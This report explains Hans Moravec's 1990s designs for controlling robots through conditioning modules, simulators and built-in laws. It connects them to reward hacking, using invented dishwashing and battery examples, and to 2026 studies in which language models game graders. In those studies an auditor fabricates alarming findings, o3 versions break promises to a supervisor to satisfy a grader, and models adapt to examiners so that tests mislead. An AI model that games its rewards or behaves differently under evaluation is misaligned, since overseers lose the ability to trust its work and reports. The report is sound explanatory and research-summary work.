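# Hans Moravec's designs for controlling future robots: pleasure and pain signals, simulators and built-in laws

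## What were Moravec's universal robots?

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who spent the 1990s forecasting how robots would become as capable as people and proposing ways to keep them well behaved. His forecasts centre on what he called the universal robot, a mass-produced, general-purpose robot that runs application programs as a personal computer does. It would clean a house with one program and tune up a car with another. Moravec expected four generations of these robots between about 2000 and 2040. Small programs inside them would send pleasure and pain signals, an onboard simulator would let them rehearse their actions, and companies run entirely by machines would have the law built into their motives.

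Moravec came to these ideas from practical work. Born in Austria in 1948 and raised largely in Montreal, he built his first robot at age ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to the biography and publication list on his website, *Hans P. Moravec*. For his doctorate at Stanford University in the 1970s, he worked on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, which a large computer steered by radio. By 1980 the Cart could map an obstacle course and cross it, though Moravec (2000) wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that it took five hours to travel 30 metres, and called its performance "sluglike". In 1980 he moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. He presented his forecasts to general readers in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, which was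 published in November 1998 but dated 1999.

### Retracing animal evolution

Moravec's forecasts start from the gap between how well computers could reason and how poorly they could see and move. By 1965 computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when laboratories at MIT and Stanford gave computers cameras and arms, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) explained the gap by evolution. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things superbly. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are poor at it in absolute terms, though they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived.

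Moravec concluded from this that engineers should build intelligence from the bottom up, giving robots abilities in roughly the order in which animals acquired them and adding existing machine reasoning techniques at the end. The robots already built seemed to fit this pattern. In the 2000 article, he compared the light-seeking electronic "tortoises" of about 1950 to bacteria, a corridor-roaming robot of the early 1960s to a paramecium, and the mapping robots of the early 1990s to the tiniest fish or a middling insect.

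Moravec also compared the growth of computers with that of nervous systems. The largest nervous systems had perhaps a few hundred neurons about 570 million years ago and have about 100 billion now. Large computers went from a few hundred bits of memory around 1940 to tens of billions by 2000. When the two histories are plotted against each other, computers grow about as much in ten years as nervous systems did in 100 million, which is ten million times faster. Moravec conceded that equating one bit with one neuron was arbitrary, but pointed out that a different ratio would shift the line without changing its slope.

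The comparison measures only capacity. Bigger memories do not by themselves produce a mouse's skills, and Moravec knew that robots with enough computing power might still lack the expected abilities. In that case, he wrote in *Rise of the Robots* (*Scientific American*, December 1999), researchers would one day find particular skills that robots still could not master even when their computers matched the whole brain. He saw no evidence of a missing principle that would cause this. *Robots* (The Futurist, 1999) reported that some experts were less confident and expected human-level machines to take centuries, if they came at all.

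The analogy has another gap, which matters more for control. Natural selection shaped what animals want as well as what they can do, but a robot's designers have to supply its goals, and they can't learn how to specify them from the fossil record. Yet Moravec thought the evolutionary route spared engineers deep theory. In 2000 he wrote that "this path demands no great theories or insights", though he allowed that they might be helpful.

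### From the retina to the brain

To turn the analogy into a timetable, Moravec needed to know how much computing power would match an animal's brain. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result. For decades robotics researchers had to work with machines of about 1 MIPS. Good desktop computers reached 1,000 MIPS at the end of the 1990s.

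His yardstick was the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It does some processing of its own before any signal reaches the rest of the brain, detecting edges and motion, and robot vision programs do much the same job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a paper he wrote at the invitation of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, set out the arithmetic. The retina handles about a million patches of the image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. So:

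1,000,000 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up the retina's in proportion to weight. In the *Scientific American* version, the brain's 1,500 grams are 75,000 times the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina. Multiplying the retina's computing power by that ratio gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million.

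The retina figure is based on long experience of writing vision programs, and it hardly changed through the decade. Scaling it up to the whole brain is much less reliable, because this assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per gram as the retina. The multiplier also changed. The articles of 1991 to 1995 put the whole brain at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS, only 10,000 times the retina. Moravec looked for support in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured the fraction. In 2000 he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

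### The four generations

The fullest timetable is in Moravec (1993), *The Age of Robots*. The table sets its figures beside those he gave in 1999 and 2000.

| Generation | Dates (1993) | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (1999, 2000) | Animal comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Reptile; later a lizard | Seeing, moving and handling objects in ordinary surroundings |
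| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mammal; later a mouse | Learning from positive and negative signals |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Primate; later a monkey | Simulating the world and rehearsing in it |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 (as printed) | 100,000,000 | Human | Reasoning, language and general instructions |

The 3,000,000 for the fourth generation is almost certainly a misprint for 30,000,000. In 1993 Moravec assumed that computing improves a thousandfold every twenty years, or about thirtyfold per decade. The figures for the first three generations rise at that rate, but the printed figure for the fourth is only three times the third. It would also give a "human-class" robot less than a third of the 10 million MIPS that Moravec assigns to the human brain in the same article, and make it no faster than the factory supercomputers he predicts there for 2010.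 Moravec (1995), in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, repeated the timetable with 30,000,000 for the fourth generation and the other figures unchanged.

With that correction, the later figures are three to five times the earlier ones at every stage. In 1999 Moravec still expected the first generation by 2010 and the fourth by 2040. He could require more computing power by the same dates because he now believed that the power available at a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, instead of every two years.

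Moravec's date for the first universal robots varied. In the slides for his talk *Robots*, which his publication list dates to October 2000, he predicted only a self-sufficient vacuum cleaner for 2010, universal robots for 2020, and the skills of larger mammals for 2030. The article he finished two months later went back to "perhaps by 2010" for universal robots. The order of the stages is therefore a steadier part of his forecast than the dates.

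### A lizard with the personality of a washing machine

Moravec could describe the first-generation robot in the most detail because its parts existed in laboratories. It would be about as big, heavy and strong as a person, so that it could pass through doors and reach shelves. A caption in Moravec's *Figure from ROBOT* (1998) describes a wheeled base and a central post on which arms, cameras and other attachments ride up and down. It likens the spindly robot to the enchanted broomsticks in Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

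A computer of 1,000 MIPS would let the robot keep a coarse map of its surroundings while it drove. It could make a finer map of its workspace, pick out objects and guide an arm while standing still. Application programs would combine these skills into tasks such as delivering stock in a warehouse, weeding a lawn or cooking a particular gourmet dish. Factories, warehouses and offices would buy the robots first, and households would follow as prices fell. Moravec expected some uses to surprise the manufacturers, as had happened with computers.

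People control such a robot by writing a program, which it follows step by step. Supercomputers at the factory do any learning the skills require, under human supervision, and the robot receives the fixed results. If it bangs its elbow while chopping beef in a cramped kitchen, it will keep banging it, and the owner must find it another place to work or, as Moravec put it in 1991, "beg the software manufacturer for a fix". He called these machines "literal-minded slaves" and said they would have the brain power of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine".

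The failures Moravec knew from real robots were mostly navigation errors. In the 1990s, customers sent back machines that ran well for a month and then got stuck in corners, rolled over employees' feet or fell down stairs. They would accept no less than about six months without trouble. *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review of the book for a mathematicians' newsletter, mentions a robot that was taken out of service after a month because it blundered down a staircase inside a marked "no robot zone". These robots failed to recognize where they were, rather than pursuing the wrong goal, so better maps were a sensible remedy. A roboticist with this experience had good reason to think that perception was hard to get right and that motives would be easy by comparison.

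### Ten years of the same designs

The designs predate the 1999 book and the *Scientific American* article, which is where readers mostly know them from. The 1991 article already describes all four stages and gives their dates, with a "pain" system and a "pleasure" system for the second stage and simulated practice for the third. It gives a computing figure only for the first stage. By 1993, an Austrian arts festival, the science fiction magazine *Analog* and a NASA conference volume had all printed versions of the article.

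*The Age of Robots*, of June 1993, is nearly twice as long. It adds the computing power of every generation and factory simulations for screening the robots' conditioning programs, and it describes at length how built-in laws would govern robot corporations. In 1994 it appeared in the proceedings of the first conference of the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. The 1995 version shortens the account of the generations and keeps the passages on corporate law almost word for word.

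Moravec's later accounts mostly condensed his earlier ones. *Robots Among Us* (1999), the draft of the *Scientific American* article, covers each generation of robots in about a paragraph, and the published version gives the laws for corporations a single sentence. In the 1993 article, Moravec had warned that the programs shaping a robot's habits would interact in ways too complex to predict, but the magazine version says only that second-generation robots would "slowly but surely" get better at their work. The magazine version is the best known, and readers who judge Moravec's foresight by it alone will underrate him.

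The book covers the same ground at greater length. According to Case, its fourth chapter describes four generations of robots, about ten years apart, with lizard-like perception, mouse-like adaptability, monkey-like imagination and human reasoning. According to the synopsis in Moravec's *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the fifth chapter suggests ways to create "tame" superintelligences that would protect and support people for a while, which would take "advance planning and diligent maintenance". This report quotes the designs from the articles, where most of them appeared five years before the book.

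### Four terms for what can go wrong

Researchers now have names for the ways a machine built on rewards and rules can fail to do what its makers wanted. Judging Moravec's designs requires four of these terms.

A *reward* is a numerical signal that a learning system is trained to increase. Moravec's pleasure and pain signals are rewards. A household robot might receive a positive number for finishing the dishes quickly and a negative one for breaking a plate. It would learn to favour the actions that preceded positive numbers.

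A *misspecified goal* is a reward, rule or instruction that leaves out or distorts part of what its author wanted. For example, Disney's apprentice orders a broomstick to carry water to the cistern but provides no way for it to stop, so it floods the house. Moravec borrowed the broomstick for its shape, though he could also have used its story to illustrate this problem.

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on a reward signal in a way its designer did not intend. Moravec suggested in 1991 that a robot could receive a pleasure signal whenever it heard the word "good", so that its owner could train it with praise. Suppose such a robot learns that the word comes up often on television, and spends all evening dusting the living room with the set on. It would receive more pleasure signals but leave the kitchen dirty.

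A *value mismatch* is a difference between what a machine pursues and what the people affected by it care about. It can arise even when the instructions are exactly right. For example, if an owner asks for the floors to be done by morning, a robot that vacuums at 3 a.m. does what the owner asked but keeps the neighbour downstairs awake.

Moravec's first-generation robots can already have misspecified goals, because a program can leave something out, such as the need to avoid waking the neighbour, whether or not the robot learns. Reward hacking requires a machine that changes its behaviour in response to a signal, which Moravec's timetable places in the second generation.

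## How would pleasure and pain signals shape a robot?

Moravec's second-generation robot can learn because its programs give it choices. A first-generation program is a fixed sequence of steps A, B and C. In a second-generation program, each step has several versions, so the robot does A1, A2 or A3, then B1, B2 or B3. In Moravec's 1991 example, A1 is chopping beef with the right hand and A2 is chopping it with the left. He later mentioned gripping something overhand or underhand, and working indoors or outdoors. Each version has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the robot favours it over the other versions of the same step.

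Alongside its application program, the robot runs small programs that each respond to one kind of event. In 1991 Moravec divided these into a "pain" system and a "pleasure" system, and by 1995 he called them conditioning modules. A module that detects trouble, such as a collision, lowers the weights of the choices the robot has just made, and one that detects something good, such as well-charged batteries or a job finished quickly, raises them. Moravec wrote that a robot's full set of modules, its conditioning suite, would define its likes and dislikes and gradually shape its personality. A first-generation robot, by contrast, has only the personality of the program it is running.

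In the 1993 version, Moravec described the general principle as closing the loop, meaning that the robot evaluates what each action did and uses the result to improve the process that produced it. In the simplest technique, an alternative that succeeds becomes more likely "in similar circumstances", so a robot could learn to chop left-handed in a cramped kitchen and right-handed in a roomy one. He also expected robots to use faster methods, including neural networks, which learn by adjusting many numerical settings a little at a time. He said these techniques would bring "new pitfalls" along with new abilities.

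### Learning to make Beef Stroganoff

Moravec gave no formula for changing the weights or for turning them into choices, but a simple invented rule can show how the design would work. Suppose the robot picks each hand with a probability proportional to its weight. A clean job adds 1 to the weight of the hand that did it, and a banged elbow subtracts 2, though no weight can fall below 1. The software supplier has set the right hand's weight to 10 and the left's to 5, because right-handed chopping works better in most kitchens. In this kitchen, the robot's right elbow hits a cabinet every time it chops with its right hand.

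| Dinner | Hand used | Result | Right weight | Left weight | Chance of using the right hand next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 1 | Right | Bang | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| 2 | Right | Bang | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| 3 | Left | Clean | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | Right | Bang | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| 5 | Left | Clean | 4 | 7 | 36% |
| 6 | Left | Clean | 4 | 8 | 33% |

After six dinners the robot uses its right hand one time in three, down from two times in three. It doesn't need a concept of a cabinet to make this change. It will still try the right hand now and then, which is how it would discover that the owner had moved the cabinet.

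The details of the rule matter more than Moravec's description suggests. If a bang subtracted 9 points instead of 2, a single collision would lower the right hand's score from 10 to 1 and its chance of being chosen to 17%. One unlucky knock could then make the robot mostly avoid a good method for weeks. If a bang subtracted only a tenth of a point, the cabinet would be badly dented before the robot's behavior changed noticeably. Moravec's robot makes "a number of false starts" and then most probably finds its own solution, but the number of false starts depends on values he didn't specify.

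An owner could also condition the robot by voice, with one module detecting the word "good" and another detecting "bad". In 1991 Moravec compared this to training a small mammal, and in 1995 to training circus animals. To learn a completely new task this way, the robot would need a very general control program that permits almost any action at any step.

Moravec expected this to be slow. For example, a task with five steps and ten possible actions at each step has 100,000 possible sequences. If the owner says "good" only when the whole task is done correctly, a robot choosing at random will earn praise about once in 100,000 attempts. If the owner instead praises each correct step, the robot needs about ten tries per step, or fifty in all. Animal trainers reward partial successes for the same reason. The method depends on a patient person who watches the robot and can tell which partial successes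 lead towards the goal.

In 1993 Moravec wrote that the conditioning suite "might, in time, censor an entire application program" that gave consistently negative results. Suppose that each evening the robot makes Stroganoff, it loses 3 points for knocks and gains 1 point for finishing. Cooking then scores −2, while standing idle scores 0. If the robot treats "run this program" as one more weighted choice, it will eventually stop making Stroganoff. This is useful when the program is faulty, but the same mechanism would also make a robot give up a chore that is merely difficult, even though the owner still wants it done.

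### Turing's machine and reinforcement learning

The idea of controlling a machine with pleasure and pain signals was more than forty years old by 1991. In the late 1940s the mathematician Alan Turing designed what he called a P-type machine. In *Child machines*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes it as a computer with an incomplete program. The machine fills the gaps with tentative instructions, which a pain input cancels and a pleasure input makes permanent. Turing hypothesized that these two inputs might be enough to organize a machine, since training a child depends so heavily on rewards and punishments.

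Turing called the result of his own trial disappointing. He had no suitable computer, so he used "paper machines", people who followed the rules with pencil and paper. His procedure included letting the machine run with the pain input switched on continuously, and it learned so slowly that it "needed a great deal of teaching". He had also seen that two signals carry very little information. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. So Turing wanted further, "unemotional" inputs through which a teacher could tell the machine things directly.

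Moravec's robot has such inputs, because its application programs already contain most of what it needs to know, and conditioning only chooses among their alternatives. Later experience can also reverse his weights, unlike Turing's permanent instructions. The most important difference for control is the source of the signals. Turing intended the machine to receive pain when its behaviour was wrong and pleasure when it was particularly right, which requires a teacher who can judge. In Moravec's design, most of the signals come from modules inside the robot. A teacher may object to something nobody anticipated, such as a robot drying the dishes with the curtains, but a module responds only to the event its programmer described.

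By the 1990s a field called reinforcement learning had given this kind of learning a mathematical form. The learner, or agent, observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward. Its objective is to find the way of behaving that maximizes its expected total reward:

expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps after r₁ is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9.

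Many in the field went further and assumed that any goal at all can take this form. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the reward hypothesis and count it among the dogmas that have shaped the field. Moravec described how signals would change a robot's habits, but he did not write down the quantity that the changes would increase. That makes his design easy to picture, but it hides a question that the formula makes clear, which is whether the behaviour with the highest total reward is the behaviour the owner wants.

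### What Moravec left to the engineers

When a signal arrives, the robot has to work out which of its earlier choices deserves the credit or blame. In 1991 Moravec proposed that a pain signal would lower the weights of "recently invoked branches". This works well enough for a banged elbow, where the cause came a fraction of a second before, but less well for cooking dinner, where the mistake may be several steps back. Suppose the robot chops, browns, simmers, plates and serves some beef, and the owner takes a bite and says "bad" because the pieces are too thick. If the signal takes 8 points from the latest step and the penalty halves with each step back, serving loses 8 points, plating 4, simmering 2, browning 1 and chopping half a point. Serving is therefore blamed sixteen times as heavily as chopping, the step that caused the problem.

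Reinforcement learning already had a better answer. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps an estimate Q of how much future reward each action leads to in each situation. After acting, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × (best Q in the next situation) − Q(s, a)]

The letter s stands for the situation, a for the action, r for the reward, and α for the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and a good dinner earns 10 points when it is served. After the first dinner, the estimate for serving is 5. At the second, plating earns no reward, but it leads to a situation where the best estimate is 5, so the estimate for plating rises to 2.25. At the third, the estimate for simmering rises to about 1. The credit moves back one step per dinner until it reaches chopping. Turing had described something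 similar in words. Proudfoot reports that he expected a machine to come to treat certain conditions as desirable because they had constantly accompanied pleasure in the past, so that the schoolmaster would no longer have to "apply the cane".

Better credit assignment makes a robot more effective at earning whatever rewards it is given, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each module gets relative to the others. For example, if the robot earns 1 point for every minute it saves and loses 2 for every collision, it will ram a cabinet whenever doing so saves three minutes.

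Even Moravec's seemingly harmless module for rewarding charged batteries needs careful design. Suppose it gives the robot 1 point for every minute the battery is nearly full, and an hour of housework earns 20 points. An hour in the charging dock then earns 60, so a robot that is free to choose between them will stay plugged in. Rewarding the robot once per recharge would avoid this, unless it learned to run its battery down on purpose. Moravec listed the events that modules might detect, but he gave no amounts and did not say how often a module would reward the robot.

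He also did not settle who would choose the modules. In the 1993 article, factories test candidate suites, which suggests that manufacturers would pick them. The owner's "good" and "bad" would then add to the modules' signals. Manufacturers and owners may want different things, and no module represents the neighbour downstairs. A manufacturer that advertises a clean house in an hour has a reason to reward its robots strongly for speed, while an owner with a sleeping baby would rather reward quiet.

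### The dishes that look clean

In 2000 Moravec gave a short example of a "well-designed conditioning suite", which rewards a robot for doing a job fast and keeping its batteries charged, and punishes it for breaking or hitting something. He wrote that a robot with such a suite would "slowly learn to work increasingly well". Washing dishes is a fair test of this claim, because nothing in the suite detects whether the dishes are clean.

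Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each minute under 40 it takes to wash a load of dishes, and loses 100 points for breaking a plate. A proper wash takes 30 minutes and breaks a plate in 3% of loads, because the robot has to grip every plate firmly to scrub it. A hurried rinse takes 10 minutes and breaks a plate in 1% of loads.

Proper wash: (40 − 30) − 0.03 × 100 = 10 − 3 = 7 points

Hurried rinse: (40 − 10) − 0.01 × 100 = 30 − 1 = 29 points

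Rinsing earns four times as much reward as scrubbing, so the robot learns to rinse. By its modules' measure, its work is improving, because it is faster and breaks fewer plates. Raising the penalty for breakage would only widen the gap between the two rewards, because the robot drops plates when it scrubs.

The obvious fix is to add a dirt detector. Suppose a camera records the front of each plate as it goes into the rack, and the robot gets 40 points if the whole load looks clean. A proper wash passes this check in 95% of loads and a rinse in 20%, so the detector adds an average of 38 points to the wash and 8 to the rinse. The wash now scores 45 and the rinse 37, which solves the problem if these are the only two methods. But suppose the robot can also wipe the fronts with a damp cloth and leave the backs greasy. This takes 15 minutes, breaks a plate in 1% of loads, and passes the check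 as often as a proper wash.

| Method | Speed | Breakage | Total without detector | Detector | Total with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper wash | 10 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 45 |
| Hurried rinse | 30 | −1 | 29 | 8 | 37 |
| Wiping the fronts | 25 | −1 | 24 | 38 | 62 |

Before the manufacturer added the detector, wiping the fronts was worth less than rinsing. Now it is the best method by a wide margin. The detector has helped, since the fronts are clean, but it rewards plates that look clean to one camera, and a robot that learns from it will look for the easiest way to earn that reward. If a second camera checked the backs, the robot would gain by putting greasy plates in a dark corner of the rack, where the cameras couldn't see the grease. The owner's complaints are also a weaker safeguard than they seem. If the owner notices a greasy back once in five loads and says "bad", which subtracts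 50 points, the average load loses 10 points. Wiping the fronts still wins, by 52 points to 45, and that assumes the robot can connect a complaint at breakfast with something it did the night before.

This problem gets worse as the robot has more alternatives. If a programmer has written only a proper wash and a rinse into the program, the robot can't discover the front wipe, and the detector works. Moravec's ordinary application programs have this protection because people write the alternatives, but the general programs he proposed for voice training lack it because they permit almost any action at any step. This lets a robot learn new tricks from its owner, but also find ones that nobody wanted.

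### Moravec's warning and his remedy

Moravec did not think engineers could simply write down a good suite of modules. In the 1993 article he warned that they would interact with one another, with the control programs and with the robot's surroundings in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". Trying out rough candidates in real robots would be slow and dangerous. Some would certainly behave in unexpected ways and could damage the robot or endanger the people testing it.

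Moravec gave no example of modules interacting badly, but one is easy to construct. A module that punishes noise and one that rewards speed each seem harmless, but together they might teach a robot to skip washing the pots, which is loud and takes a long time. Twenty modules would make 190 pairs to check, and designers would also have to consider groups of three and differences between kitchens.

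Moravec's remedy was to simulate robots with different suites at work and reject the worst before anyone built them. The simulations would run on factory supercomputers, which he expected to reach about 3,000,000 MIPS by 2010, a hundred times the speed of the computer inside a second-generation robot. Even these machines could not simulate everyday life in full physical detail. Engineers would instead collect data from working robots and use it to build at least thousands of small learned models, which Moravec called interaction primitives. These would predict how ordinary things behave, such as whether a given grip can lift a given object. People would have to supervise the data collection, "lest there be too many gaps or distortions".

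This procedure is sensible and would catch many accidents. A suite that makes a robot fling crockery would fail in the first simulated kitchen. Greasy plates would be harder to catch, because the simulator would need a model of grease, which somebody would include only if they already thought that dirt mattered. Screening can show how a suite makes a robot behave, but the engineers would also need a standard for judging that behaviour. If they ranked suites by how many points the robots earned, the front wiper would win. They would have to look at the simulated plates themselves or write a program to do it, and that program would be another detector.

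Moravec's later accounts are less cautious. The 1995 version, which introduces the term "conditioning modules", leaves out both the warning about entanglement and the factory screening. By 2000, his only acknowledgment of the difficulty was the word "well-designed".

### Rewards gamed in 2026

The modern systems closest to Moravec's second-generation robots are large language models, which learn to write by predicting text and then go through reinforcement learning. In one common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group average more likely and the others less likely. This is recognizably Moravec's scheme of raising and lowering weights on alternatives, although the model has billions of weights and nobody wrote the alternatives for it.

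Some of these systems have behaved much like the dishwashing robot. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model made by the AI company Anthropic to work as an auditor, which questions another model to check for bad behavior. They first tried two rewards. One scored the auditor on how concerning its findings were. The other graded it pass or fail on target models with a bad habit planted in their instructions. The auditor learned to exploit both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established. A cleaning robot rewarded for finding dirt might similarly learn to spill things.

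Rosu and Wang then changed the detector so that a judge compared two investigations of the same target and picked the better one. Half of the training used well-behaved targets, so that false alarms were not rewarded. The new detector held up better. The small auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger Anthropic model, and kept a score of 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. So a better detector can be worthwhile, and the dishwashing example does not show that every repair fails. But Rosu and Wang could repair their rewards because they looked at what the auditor was doing and knew what a good audit was.

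A reward can also change behaviour that it does not measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple agent whose behaviour is a table of probabilities. Each action has a hidden quality, which determines its reward, and a trait, which does not affect the reward but is correlated with quality. During training with GRPO, the trait became more common when it went with high quality and rarer when it went with low quality. It could not spread if no available action showed it. The study predicts these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population when it correlates with reproductive success. Moravec's robots would be prone to this too, because a pleasure signal raises the weights of all recent choices, including those that did not contribute to it. For example, if a robot's gentlest way of scrubbing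 also leaves the tap running, rewarding gentle scrubbing will make the robot leave the tap running more often.

Moravec predicted that a suite, together with a robot's surroundings, would give each robot "a distinct character". Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, describes a toy project in which even the surroundings stayed the same. A small language model answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, and after each answer chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model but ended up somewhat different from one another. Some versions claimed to have feelings, one came to call itself the "Guardian Angel of China", and one began giving its own answers full marks in the text. When no person chooses what to reward, small accidents early in training may determine what gets rewarded.

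The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have argued for rewards much closer to Moravec's. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposed that AI agents should learn mainly from "grounded rewards", measurements of what happens in the world, instead of from people's opinions of an answer. A health assistant, for instance, might compute its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep duration and number of steps. Users' feedback would help adjust which measurements count. The measurements correspond to Moravec's conditioning modules, and the feedback corresponds to "good" and "bad".

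In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that a capable agent with such a reward would have a motive to manipulate people, or the measurements themselves, whenever that earned more reward than helping. An agent could raise the step count by getting the user fit or by getting the user to strap the tracker to a dog. User feedback improves on a fixed formula because people can object to things the formula left out. But it is also another signal that the agent can learn to influence, and a capable agent has more ways to influence a person than a robot with a damp cloth has to fool a camera.

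### Models that side with their grader

The dishwashing robot doesn't know it is cheating. Its weights have shifted towards whatever behaviour triggered pleasure signals, and nothing inside it represents the modules or the people who installed them. A language model has read a great deal about how people train AI, so unlike the robot, it can work out what its grader probably rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

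To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the leadership of OpenAI, which made the model, values honesty. In the second set, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If a model acts to satisfy the grader, the copy trained on the first set should break the promise more often.

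The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the striking change is the drop to 9%, which shows that the model could keep its promises.

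Højmark and colleagues also ran the test on trivial programming style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. On average, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, which makes it less likely that longer training had simply made the models easier to influence. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

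This is a problem for the screening that Moravec proposed, which relies on a robot behaving the same way in the simulator and in the kitchen. A model that adapts to an examiner's apparent preferences will do well in the examination, whatever it would do elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues even found models that sided with the user because they treated the contrast between grader and user as a test.

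*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. So this kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking, and it is still unclear which features of the training do.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they are spread over 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the skills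 specific to each kind. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10. In both cases, though, the model can practice working out what the grader will reward in all 10,000 attempts.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* sorts an AI's attempts at a task into reward-seeking ones, which occur with probability p, and ordinary ones:

expected reward = p × (average reward when reward-seeking) + (1 − p) × (average reward otherwise)

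If reward-seeking attempts score higher on average, training raises p. In simulations with up to 10,000 kinds of task, reward-seeking won once the tasks were varied enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more variety it needed. The simulations assume that reward-seeking brings an advantage on average and carries over from task to task at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* itself describes the model's other simplifications, such as sorting every attempt into just two kinds, as strong and unrealistic. Readers also objected in the comments that arithmetic carries over from task to task but is not reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour general skills of every kind, and it is unclear from the argument how much of the benefit goes to the harmful ones.

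### How far language models resemble Moravec's robots

The two are most alike in their basic mechanism. In both, a number that summarizes success makes some behaviour more likely and some less, and the signal's designers can't foresee all the behaviour it will produce. Moravec's remark that a suite shapes a robot's character is also still largely accurate.

But Moravec's second-generation robots would keep adjusting their weights in their owners' kitchens, whereas a language model typically does its reinforcement learning at the developer's data centre and is then released with its weights fixed. In this respect it is more like his first generation, whose programs contain what he called "the frozen results of learning". Because the weights are fixed, developers can test a model before anyone uses it, but a user who says "bad" to it has no lasting effect on it.

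Language models also acquire abilities in a different order. Moravec's robots were to have the abilities of a mouse before those of a person, and a mouse-like robot could trick a camera but could not reason about its manufacturer. Moravec expected robots to model the people around them only in the third generation, a decade after they began to learn from rewards. Language models learned from human writing first, so they could already reason about graders when reinforcement learning began.

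Most real robots do not yet learn from rewards. According to Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, most of the computing used to train language models now goes into reinforcement learning, while robot laboratories still rely mainly on imitation, in which a machine learns to copy recorded human actions. Vedder considers getting reinforcement learning to work for robots the last big research problem in the field. He expects the solution to come from practice in simulators, where Moravec's third generation was also to do most of its learning.

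## What would a robot gain by simulating its world?

A second-generation robot has to make mistakes in its owner's kitchen, such as banging its elbow or ruining a dinner, before its weights change. Moravec thought teaching such robots would be so tedious that manufacturers would build a third generation to practise in simulation first. He expected that by the 2020s a robot's onboard computer would be roughly as powerful as the factory computers that had screened the second generation's conditioning suites, so each robot could carry its own simulator.

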